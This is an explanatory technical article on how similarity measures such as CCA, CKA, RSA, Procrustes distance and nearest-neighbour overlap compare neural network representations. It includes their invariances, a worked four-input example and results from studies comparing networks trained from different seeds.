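# How the choice of similarity measure changes the conclusions of representation comparison studies

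## What the similarity measures compute

For each input, such as an image or a sentence, every layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit in the layer. Stacking a layer's lists for a thousand inputs gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. Brain recordings take the same form, with one row per stimulus and one column per neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). Researchers compare these matrices to ask whether two networks that started from different random weights have learned the same thing, how a network changes during training, or which artificial network most resembles a region of the visual cortex.

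A similarity measure is a function that takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one number. There is no standard measure. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe more than 50, counting those that compare networks' outputs rather than their activations, and note that different measures can give materially different results on the same pair of models. Much of the disagreement arises because measures have different invariances, which are changes to a representation, such as a rotation or a rescaling, that leave the score the same. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which differences between two networks to ignore.

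### Why the units do not line up

Subtracting one matrix from another of the same size is not a reliable way to compare them, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest reason. Rows correspond across two networks because the inputs are the same, but columns don't, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If we shuffle the units in one layer and move their connections with them, the network behaves exactly as before. The old and new matrices still differ a great deal, because column 12 now holds what column 40 used to hold.

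Two separately trained networks usually differ by more than the order of their units. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, note that networks tend to reach apparently distinct solutions in which one-to-one matches between units are hard to find. The 2013 review *Representational geometry* describes the same problem in neuroscience, where matching a voxel in one brain to a voxel in another or to a unit of a model is difficult and generally requires a separate experimental data set.

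There are two ways to handle this. One is to find a transformation that aligns the columns of one matrix with those of the other, then score the fit. The other is to leave the columns unmatched, compare the inputs with one another within each representation, and check whether the two patterns of comparison agree.

Similarity scores have no natural unit. Klabunde and colleagues point out that, unless a score is perfect, it usually doesn't show how similar two representations are, partly because factors such as layer width can shift the range of scores. So most studies make ordinal claims. Williams and colleagues describe studies as reporting that network A is more similar to B than to C. A CKA of 0.7 between two networks is not very informative until one knows what CKA gives for a comparison with a third network and for two unrelated networks.

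In the formulas below, $X$ is a representation with $n$ rows (inputs) and $p$ columns (units), and $Y$ is another representation of the same $n$ inputs with $q$ columns, where $p \le q$. Each column is centered to have mean zero. The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

### CCA and its two variants

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a unit as the vector of its responses to the $n$ inputs. A layer is then the subspace that its units' vectors span, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s, measures how closely two such subspaces line up.

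It works one direction at a time. First, choose a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,\,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xa,\;Yb).$$

Then find the next best pair, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same representation. Repeating this gives $p$ canonical correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots\ge\rho_p$, each between 0 and 1. Mean CCA is their average:

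$$\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i .$$

In practice, studies compute the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ directly as the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$, where $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspaces as the columns of $X$ and $Y$. Some studies average $\rho_i^2$ instead of $\rho_i$, which gives a different number under the same name.

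Mean CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map. Replacing $X$ with $XA$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, doesn't change the subspace spanned by the columns, so every $\rho_i$ stays the same. These maps include rotations and also stretches that make one direction a hundred times larger than another. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property, and there is a good argument for it. The next layer multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so changing $X$ to $XA$ and $W$ to $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product and everything the network does afterwards unchanged.

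In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against full linear invariance because training by gradient descent depends on the scale of each direction, even if the finished network's output does not. They also observed that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of large variance, and that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those directions, are similar too. A measure with full linear invariance discards this information. It also can't meaningfully compare layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs.

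Both variants of CCA try to put some of the information about size back. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) adds a step before the comparison. The analyst finds the principal components of each representation (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variance each explains), keeps just enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, and drops the rest as noise. Raghu and colleagues generally kept 99%. Then

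$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}}(\tilde X,\tilde Y),$$

where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the trimmed representations. A rotation does not affect which directions survive. A stretch can, so SVCCA has the full linear invariance only when the same directions survive the cut.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues introduced, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Let $h_i=Xa_i$ be the $i$-th canonical direction of $X$, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ the $j$-th column of $X$. Then

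$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i,\qquad \alpha_i\propto\sum_j\left|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\right|,$$

with the weights $\alpha_i$ summing to one. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the original activations. In a synthetic test with some shared and some unshared dimensions, Morcos and colleagues found that the plain mean underestimated the shared part as the noise dimensions grew in number, while the weighted mean held up well. The price is that the weights come from $X$ alone, so $\text{PWCCA}(X,Y)$ and $\text{PWCCA}(Y,X)$ can differ. And since the formula adds up absolute values unit by unit, rotating $X$ changes the weights. This is odd behaviour for a member of the CCA family, and easy to overlook.

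### CKA and RSA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compare relations between inputs instead of comparing units directly. For each representation, both start with an $n\times n$ table that records how each of the $n$ inputs relates to every other input.

For linear CKA the table is $XX^\top$, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the inner product of the activations for inputs $a$ and $b$. CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Thanks to an identity that Kornblith and colleagues use, one can compute it without ever building the tables:

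$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. If $U$ is a rotation, then $(XU)(XU)^\top=XX^\top$, so CKA ignores rotations. It ignores a rescaling of the whole representation as well, because the constant cancels. It does not ignore stretches along particular directions, and Kornblith and colleagues show exactly how they enter. Write $s_i$ for the principal directions of $X$ and $\lambda_i$ for the amount of variance along each, up to a constant, and $t_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the same quantities in $Y$. Then

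$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle s_i,t_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Without the $\lambda$s and $\mu$s, the numerator divided by $p$ is the mean squared version of CCA. Linear CKA is therefore CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, so the few directions with the most variance can determine the score. CKA can also replace the inner product with another kernel (a function that scores how alike two inputs' activations are), such as a Gaussian one that emphasises small distances over large ones, though Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the linear and Gaussian kernels in most experiments. CKA also has a debiased estimator, which matters most when there are more units than inputs.

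RSA came from neuroscience. Its table holds dissimilarities: $D^X_{ab}$ is the distance between the activations for inputs $a$ and $b$. The table is symmetric, so the analyst takes only the $n(n-1)/2$ entries on one side of the diagonal, lays them out as a vector, does the same for $Y$, and correlates the two:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}\!\left(\operatorname{vec}D^X,\ \operatorname{vec}D^Y\right).$$

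RSA fixes neither the distance nor the correlation. The neuroscientists who introduced it in 2008 built their tables from Pearson correlations between activation patterns and compared the tables using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every value by its rank. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) keeps Spearman but uses Euclidean distance. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, use one minus Pearson correlation as the distance and Pearson again for the comparison. With Spearman, RSA is sensitive "only to ordinal structure, not absolute distances" (*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, 2026), whereas with Pearson the sizes of the distances also affect the result.

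The choice of distance also changes RSA's invariances. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum of inner products, $\|x_a\|^2+\|x_b\|^2-2\langle x_a,x_b\rangle$. *The Geometry of Updates* uses this to prove that RSA with this distance depends only on the inner products among inputs, so rotations don't change it. RSA with correlation distance is not invariant to rotations in general, although Wu and colleagues describe their version as invariant. Suppose two units respond $(1,0)$ to one input and $(0,1)$ to another. The correlation across the units is $-1$, so the distance is 2. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, whose correlation is $+1$ and whose distance is 0. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt2$ both times. The correlation changes because Pearson correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and that average depends on the choice of axes.

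### Procrustes distance and shared neighbours

Procrustes distance takes the first way around the problem of unmatched units, but permits only rotations and reflections. It is whatever difference remains after the best rotation $Q$ of one representation onto the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\left(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Unlike the other scores here it is a distance, so smaller means more similar.

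It is also a metric in the mathematical sense. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Williams and colleagues show that the usual measures based on CCA, CKA and RSA can violate this rule, which matters when someone wants to cluster hundreds of networks and not just compare three. (The repair can be small: taking the arccosine of the average canonical correlation turns it into a proper metric.)

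Raw Procrustes distance depends on overall scale, so many analysts first divide each matrix by its norm. When the two layers have different widths, they may pad the narrower one with columns of zeros or reduce the wider one with principal components. Studies also report different quantities under the name "Procrustes". Wu and colleagues report the average correlation between matched units after the rotation, computed on inputs held out from the fit, while *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports the share of variance explained.

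Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap keeps much less of the geometry. For each input $i$, list the $k$ inputs whose activations lie closest to it in $X$, call this set $N_k^X(i)$, and do the same in $Y$. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right|}{k}.$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world, brought this measure into wide use. The measure was chosen after first attempts with CKA revealed only "a very weak trend of alignment between models". The paper explains that CKA's definition of alignment may be too strict for the purpose. That is a legitimate reason, since a theory about local structure calls for a local measure, but it means that the choice of measure was not independent of the finding.

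*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far away they are. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes explicit, any transformation that preserves the neighbour sets therefore leaves the score unchanged. Such transformations include rotations, rescalings, and many distortions of long-range distances.

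The overlap also depends on the settings used to compute it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it trivially tends to 1 as $k$ approaches the number of inputs, and that the 2024 paper used $k=10$. Adding inputs can also change the overlap, because each input then has new candidates for its nearest neighbours. Ties can affect the result too, so *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes a fixed tie-breaking rule in its definition.

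### Sparse codes, active sets and decoder vectors

All of these measures accept that single units mean little on their own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find units that do mean something. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. An SAE is a separate, small network that researchers train on one layer's activations to rewrite them in more readable terms. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ of non-negative numbers, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from $z$:

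$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad x\approx c+\sum_j z_j\,d_j .$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training determines $W$, $b$, $c$ and the vectors $d_j$. Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one latent, and $d_j$ is that latent's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The set of all decoder vectors is the SAE's dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than the layer has units. Training reduces reconstruction error while pushing most entries of $z$ to zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the few largest activations, so $z$ is a sparse code. Researchers hope that each latent captures one feature, meaning one property of the input or of the model's computation, such as "this text is in French". They have to test whether a given latent does.

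The active set of an input is the set of SAE latents whose activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero. L0 is the average size of the active set and measures how sparse the code is. The firing rate of a latent is the share of inputs on which it is active. The firing rates of all latents sum to L0, so an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 has an average firing rate of 0.4%. Firing rates can vary widely, with some latents active on nearly every input and others on almost none. Latents that are nearly always active appear in almost any two active sets, whether or not the inputs have anything in common.

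Two inputs that pass through the same SAE have codes whose entries do correspond, one latent to one latent, so the comparison can be direct. Jaccard similarity compares the active sets $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Cosine similarity compares the codes as vectors:

$$\cos(z,z')=\frac{\langle z,z'\rangle}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}.$$

Jaccard and cosine similarity can give very different results because Jaccard similarity ignores magnitudes, while a single large activation can dominate the cosine. The codes $(10,1,1,0,0)$ and $(10,0,0,1,1)$ share only one of five active latents, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.2, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the shared latent has the largest activation in both. The codes $(10,1,1)$ and $(1,1,10)$ have the same active latents, so their Jaccard similarity is 1, but their cosine similarity is 0.21 because their largest activations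 are on different latents.

Jaccard similarity is also usually lower than the fraction of members that two sets share. Two sets of ten with five members in common share half their members, but their Jaccard similarity is one third. Some studies of nearest neighbours use Jaccard similarity and others divide the number of shared neighbours by $k$, so their results are not directly comparable.

Cosine similarity can also compare decoder vectors. If two SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, their decoder vectors lie in the same space, and a cosine near 1 between $d_j$ in one SAE and $d'_k$ in the other means that the two latents add nearly the same direction. This comparison does not depend on when either latent fires. It requires a rule for pairing latents (the best match for each, or a strict one-to-one assignment) and a cutoff for calling a pair a match. Klabunde and colleagues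 point out that a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a high cutoff is less strict than it may look. If the SAEs were trained on different models, the spaces have no common axes, and an analyst has to compare activations over a shared set of inputs instead.

### What each measure ignores

In the table, "yes" means that the change leaves the score the same. For measures on whole representations, this holds even if only one of the two representations is changed. For cosines between single vectors, a rotation leaves the score the same only if it is applied to both vectors. "Rescaling" means multiplying all values by the same positive constant.

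| Measure | Ignores invertible linear maps? | Ignores rotations? | Ignores rescaling? | Ignores magnitudes? | Left to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes: strong and weak directions count alike | average of $\rho$ or of $\rho^2$ |
| SVCCA | only if the same directions survive the cut | yes | yes | partly: size decides which directions survive | variance cutoff |
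| PWCCA | only on the side that does not supply the weights | only on that side | yes | no | which side supplies the weights |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes | no: strong directions dominate | kernel, debiasing |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | no | yes | yes | with Spearman, all but the order of the distances | distance, correlation |
| RSA, correlation distance | no | no | yes | with Spearman, all but the order of the distances | distance, correlation |
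| Procrustes distance | no | yes | only after normalising | no | normalisation, treatment of unequal widths |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | no | yes | yes | all but who is near whom | $k$, distance, number of inputs, ties |
| Jaccard on active sets | no | no | yes, at threshold zero | yes | activation threshold |
| Cosine between codes | no | yes | yes | only the overall length of each code | centring or weighting of latents |
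| Cosine between decoder vectors | no | yes | yes | only the length of each vector | pairing rule, cutoff for a match |

Preprocessing also affects what a measure computes. For example, subtracting column means makes any measure insensitive to a constant shift in the activations. For image networks whose layers output a grid of positions, the analyst must also decide whether to treat each position as a separate row or as a separate set of columns.

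### A worked example with four inputs

A case small enough for hand calculation shows the invariances at work. Take four inputs and two patterns of response to them,

$$u=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad v=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1).$$

The response patterns $u$ and $v$ over four inputs are uncorrelated, and each has mean zero and length one. Network $X=[u,v]$ has two units that respond as $u$ and $v$. Network $Y=[10u,v]$ has the same two units, except that the first responds ten times as strongly. When the inputs are plotted as points with one axis per unit, they form the corners of a square with sides of length 1 in $X$ and a rectangle 10 long and 1 wide in $Y$.

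**Mean CCA is 1.** The columns of $X$ and of $Y$ span the same subspace. The best pair of weighted sums is $u$ with $10u$, and the next is $v$ with $v$. Both pairs correlate perfectly, so $\rho_1=\rho_2=1$ and the average is 1. This happens because CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps, and $Y$ is $X$ times a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1.

**RSA with Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation is about 0.87.** Four points make six pairs. In $X$, the four sides of the square have length 1 and the two diagonals have length $\sqrt2$. In $Y$, two sides have length 1, two have length 10, and the diagonals have length $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$. Tied values share the average of their ranks. With the pairs in the order 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, the ranks are

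$$X:\ (2.5,\,2.5,\,5.5,\,5.5,\,2.5,\,2.5),\qquad Y:\ (1.5,\,3.5,\,5.5,\,5.5,\,3.5,\,1.5).$$

The mean rank is 3.5. The products of the deviations from it sum to 12, and the squared deviations sum to 12 for $X$ and 16 for $Y$, which gives a correlation of $12/\sqrt{12\times16}\approx0.87$. RSA is sensitive to the stretch because stretching changes the distances. But Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances, and the stretch doesn't reverse the order of any two. The entire loss of 0.13 occurs because the stretch breaks a tie among the four sides.

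**Linear CKA is about 0.71.** Since $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length one, $Y^\top X$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, and its squared norm is $100+1=101$. $X^\top X$ has the entries 1 and 1, so its norm is $\sqrt2$. $Y^\top Y$ has the entries 100 and 1, so its norm is $\sqrt{10001}$. Hence

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{101}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{10001}}\approx0.71 .$$

CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, but these alone cannot turn $X$ into $Y$. In $Y$, the direction $u$ has a hundred times the variance of $v$, so CKA effectively compares a square ($X$) with a line ($Y$). Stretching $Y$ further along $u$ would barely lower the score, which approaches $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ in the limit.

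The other measures give a wider range of values. Raw Procrustes distance is 9, the amount of stretch that no rotation can undo, and it drops to 0.67 if both matrices are first scaled to norm one. Nearest-neighbour overlap is 1 with $k=2$. Every input in $X$ has two equally near neighbours, so $k=1$ requires a tie-breaking rule, and choosing the lower-numbered input in each tie gives an overlap of 0.5. RSA gives 0.87 with Spearman correlation and 0.50 with Pearson. All of these values are correct, because each measure compares the square and the rectangle in a slightly different way.

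### Reversed, weakened or unchanged

Differences between scores on one pair matter only when someone draws a conclusion from them, which requires a third representation. Let $w=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$, a pattern uncorrelated with both $u$ and $v$, and let $Z=[10u,w]$. We can then ask whether $Y$ is more like the network $X$, which has both of $Y$'s patterns at different strengths, or $Z$, which has the strong pattern at the right strength but the wrong weak pattern.

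Changing the similarity measure can affect a conclusion in three ways, one of which is to reverse it by flipping the sign of a difference or the order of a ranking. Mean CCA gives $X$ a score of 1 and $Z$ a score of 0.5, so it ranks $X$ closer to $Y$. Linear CKA gives them 0.71 and 0.9999, so it ranks $Z$ closer. Changing a setting within one measure can also reverse the ranking. RSA ranks $X$ closer with Spearman correlation (0.87 for $X$, 0.50 for $Z$) and $Z$ closer with Pearson (0.50 and nearly 1.00), while nearest-neighbour overlap ranks $Z$ closer at $k=1$ and $X$ closer at $k=2$. Choosing between the rankings requires information from outside the measures. If a later layer reads the pattern $v$, CCA's ranking is the relevant one, because $X$ and $Y$ can both supply $v$ and $Z$ cannot. If only the large-scale layout of the inputs matters, CKA's ranking is the relevant one.

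A conclusion is weakened if it keeps its direction but has less support. The gap may shrink towards the variation between training runs or towards the score of unrelated representations, or the result may hold for only some of the comparisons. PWCCA, with the weights from $Y$, still scores $X$ above $Z$, but the gap narrows to 1 versus 0.91. In SVCCA, the customary 99% cutoff discards both weak patterns, because the direction $u$ explains 99.01% of the variance in $Y$ and in $Z$, so $X$ and $Z$ tie at 1. A 99.5% cutoff restores the full gap. However, raw gaps on different scales are not comparable, so a smaller number alone does not show that a conclusion has weakened.

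A conclusion is unchanged if its direction and rough size both hold across measures. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance to 27 representations and found that all three ranked them similarly. Under each measure, pre-trained models had an advantage over hand-designed spectral features of the same order of magnitude. When the control representations were excluded, the measures agreed markedly less on the order of the remaining 16, so the broad conclusion held but the finer ranking had weaker support. Such agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of measures suggests, because linear CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distance all depend only on the inner products among inputs, and none of them can detect a difference that leaves those inner products unchanged.

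## CCA and CKA on networks trained from different random seeds

Two training runs of the same network on the same data usually differ in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. The finished networks tend to have about the same accuracy but very different weights. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether their layers represent the inputs in the same way, depending on the similarity measure. In 2017 a study based on CCA found that the middle layers of image networks differed between seeds. In 2019 a study using CKA matched those layers almost perfectly across seeds, and CKA became a common choice for such comparisons. Later tests that checked the measures against what the networks can do have not consistently favoured either one.

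### What SVCCA and PWCCA appeared to show

Raghu and colleagues ran most of their SVCCA experiments on image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared each layer at many points during training with the layers of the finished network. Layers near the input settled into their final form first, and most later layers followed in order. If so, it should be safe to stop updating the lower layers partway through training. They tested this method, which they called Freeze Training, and found that it saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images. These results support the finding without relying on any similarity measure.

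They also compared two networks trained from different seeds. In one layer with 512 units, the 25 directions that the networks shared most strongly were enough for nearly full accuracy. When they compared whole layers, however, only the first and last layers were similar across seeds.

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to study what makes networks from different seeds more or less alike. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Early layers were equally similar in all the networks. In later layers, the true-label networks were much more alike than the memorising ones, and two memorising networks differed as much as a memorising network and a true-label one. Unweighted CCA gave the same broad pattern, but only PWCCA showed the true-label networks becoming more alike again in the last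 two layers.

Wider networks were also more similar to each other than narrow ones were. Across the groups, PWCCA distance and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, but both also varied with width, so this doesn't show that the distance predicts accuracy among networks of the same width. In another experiment with 200 networks, PWCCA revealed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate (the size of each training step). An earlier study had found nearly the same clusters by deleting parts of the networks and measuring how much accuracy they kept, so the clusters have independent support.

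Even among the normal networks, distances in the later layers were well above zero, and Morcos and colleagues concluded that the solutions were quite diverse. That conclusion depends on the size of the CCA score, which is the weakest part of the method.

### Why full linear invariance fails for wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with full linear invariance carries no information about a layer with at least as many units as there are inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two representations of the same $n$ inputs, each with $p\ge n$ columns. Assume both have rank $n$, meaning no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. The proof has four steps.

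1. The $n$ rows of $X$ point in $n$ independent directions of a $p$-dimensional space. Add $p-n$ rows that fill the remaining directions. The result, $X'$, is a square invertible matrix. Extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way.
2. Let $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. This is a product of two invertible matrices, so it is invertible, and $X'A=Y'$.
3. The first $n$ rows of that equation are $XA=Y$. An invertible linear map therefore turns $X$ into $Y$.
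4. The measure $s$ ignores such maps, so for any third representation $Z$,
$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z).$$

Nothing in the proof depends on what $X$ and $Y$ represent. One could come from a trained network and the other from a network with random weights, and they would get the same score against every $Z$. For CCA that score is 1, because the columns of $X$ span every possible pattern of response to the $n$ inputs, including all the columns of $Z$. PWCCA doesn't have full linear invariance, but it is a weighted average of the same correlations, and if they all equal 1 then so does the average. (Centering the columns removes one dimension, so with centered data the problem already begins at $n-1$ dimensions.)

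The problem also grows gradually as layers get wider. On average, a random $q$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space captures a fraction $q/n$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. So if two layers are unrelated and the wider one has $q$ columns, their mean squared canonical correlation is about $q/n$. On 50,000 images, an unrelated layer with 2,000 columns would score about 0.04, and one with 10,000 columns about 0.2.

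How much the theorem undermines a study depends on how the study handles the grid of positions in image layers. Treating every position as a separate set of columns can give a layer thousands of columns. Morcos and colleagues averaged over positions instead, which left at most 512 columns in their standard networks, far fewer than the number of training images. The theorem therefore does not by itself undermine their findings.

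### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on a case where they knew the right answer. If two networks differ only in their random seeds, each layer in the first should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the second. They trained ten 10-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure gave the correct layer the highest similarity score. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

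They repeated the test on ten Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) trained to translate English into German. Each had 12 sublayers, so random guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. Each sublayer has four points where activations can be recorded, and the table gives the lowest and highest success rates across those points.

| Measure | Image networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
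|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel (0.2) | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel (0.4) | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel (0.8) | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

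Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance explained by a linear fit from the other layer. The numbers beside the Gaussian kernels are their widths as fractions of the median distance between inputs.

On the image networks, CKA almost always found the right layer, while mean CCA did much worse than chance and the other CCA measures were close to chance. Mean CCA's result suggests that it systematically favoured the wrong layers, and the high scores of wide layers may be part of the reason. Changing the variance cutoff in SVCCA didn't help at any value tested. Normalisation also mattered, since the numerator of linear CKA alone found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

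This reversed the earlier conclusion that the middle layers of image networks have little in common across seeds. The test establishes only that layers correspond, meaning that layer 5 of one network is more like layer 5 of the other than like any other layer. Even when the success rate is high, corresponding layers can still vary a good deal between seeds.

CCA did far better on Transformers, though these results get much less attention. All the measures passed, and which one did best depended on where in the sublayer the activations came from. PWCCA scored 96.1% and linear CKA 86.0% at one point, but at another PWCCA scored 88.9% and linear CKA 95.6%. Transformer layers all have the same width, and there were 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) to compare, so CCA had none of the problems described above. Its failure on image networks is therefore not evidence that it fails on language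 models.

Like PWCCA, CKA showed that wider networks are more similar to each other, so this earlier conclusion did not change. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating layers, more than half of its layers had very high CKA similarity to the last one. To check this result, they trained a simple classifier on each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

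Researchers still use CKA to compare models trained from different seeds. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) applied it to all 435 pairs among 30 small language models. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used it to compare the layers within each language model, and found that the pattern of similarity among layers correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. This pattern is therefore stable, but a layer in one run could still differ from its counterpart in another.

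### Testing the measures against behaviour

The layer-matching test assumes that layers at the same depth should match. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed a more general standard, that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). The paper began with two simple experiments on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, using a version with 12 layers of 768 units each.

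The first experiment tested specificity, on the assumption that a change of seed is unimportant. It compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of the same model and of a second model trained from a different seed, and averaged the results over five pairs of models. Under PWCCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did much better. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance did better than PWCCA but worse than CKA, and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

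The second experiment tested sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the trimmed layer and the original. They counted the deletions as detectable once this distance exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different seeds. To see how much the deletions mattered, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, to tell positive from negative film reviews. On the intact last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

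| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did worst on this test, although it had done best in the comparison of seeds. The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before the CKA distance exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. PWCCA was the first to exceed its own between-seed distance, even though that distance is very large.

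Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a correlation. From a collection of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. For each of the others they recorded its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, and computed the rank correlation between the two. A good measure should put representations further away the more their accuracy differs. These are the results for language models:

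| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | probe for whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | film review probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | film review probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
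| Both seeds | number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance, a method from the 1960s that neither Raghu and colleagues nor Morcos and colleagues had mentioned, came first or second in every row. Its average lead is small (0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA), so the argument for it is mostly that it never did badly relative to the others. No measure did well on the last two rows. On image networks that differed only in seed, neither Procrustes distance nor CKA had an average correlation above 0.06 with accuracy on distorted images. *ReSi* (2024) describes later benchmarks that extend this approach to other kinds of difference between networks.

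The HANS row also casts doubt on the first experiment. HANS is a set of sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it relies on shortcuts such as shared words. The row covers 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. All did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances were computed on ordinary sentences alone, yet they predicted part of this variation. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.574 for PWCCA and 0.192 for CKA. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds, which had looked like a defect, therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

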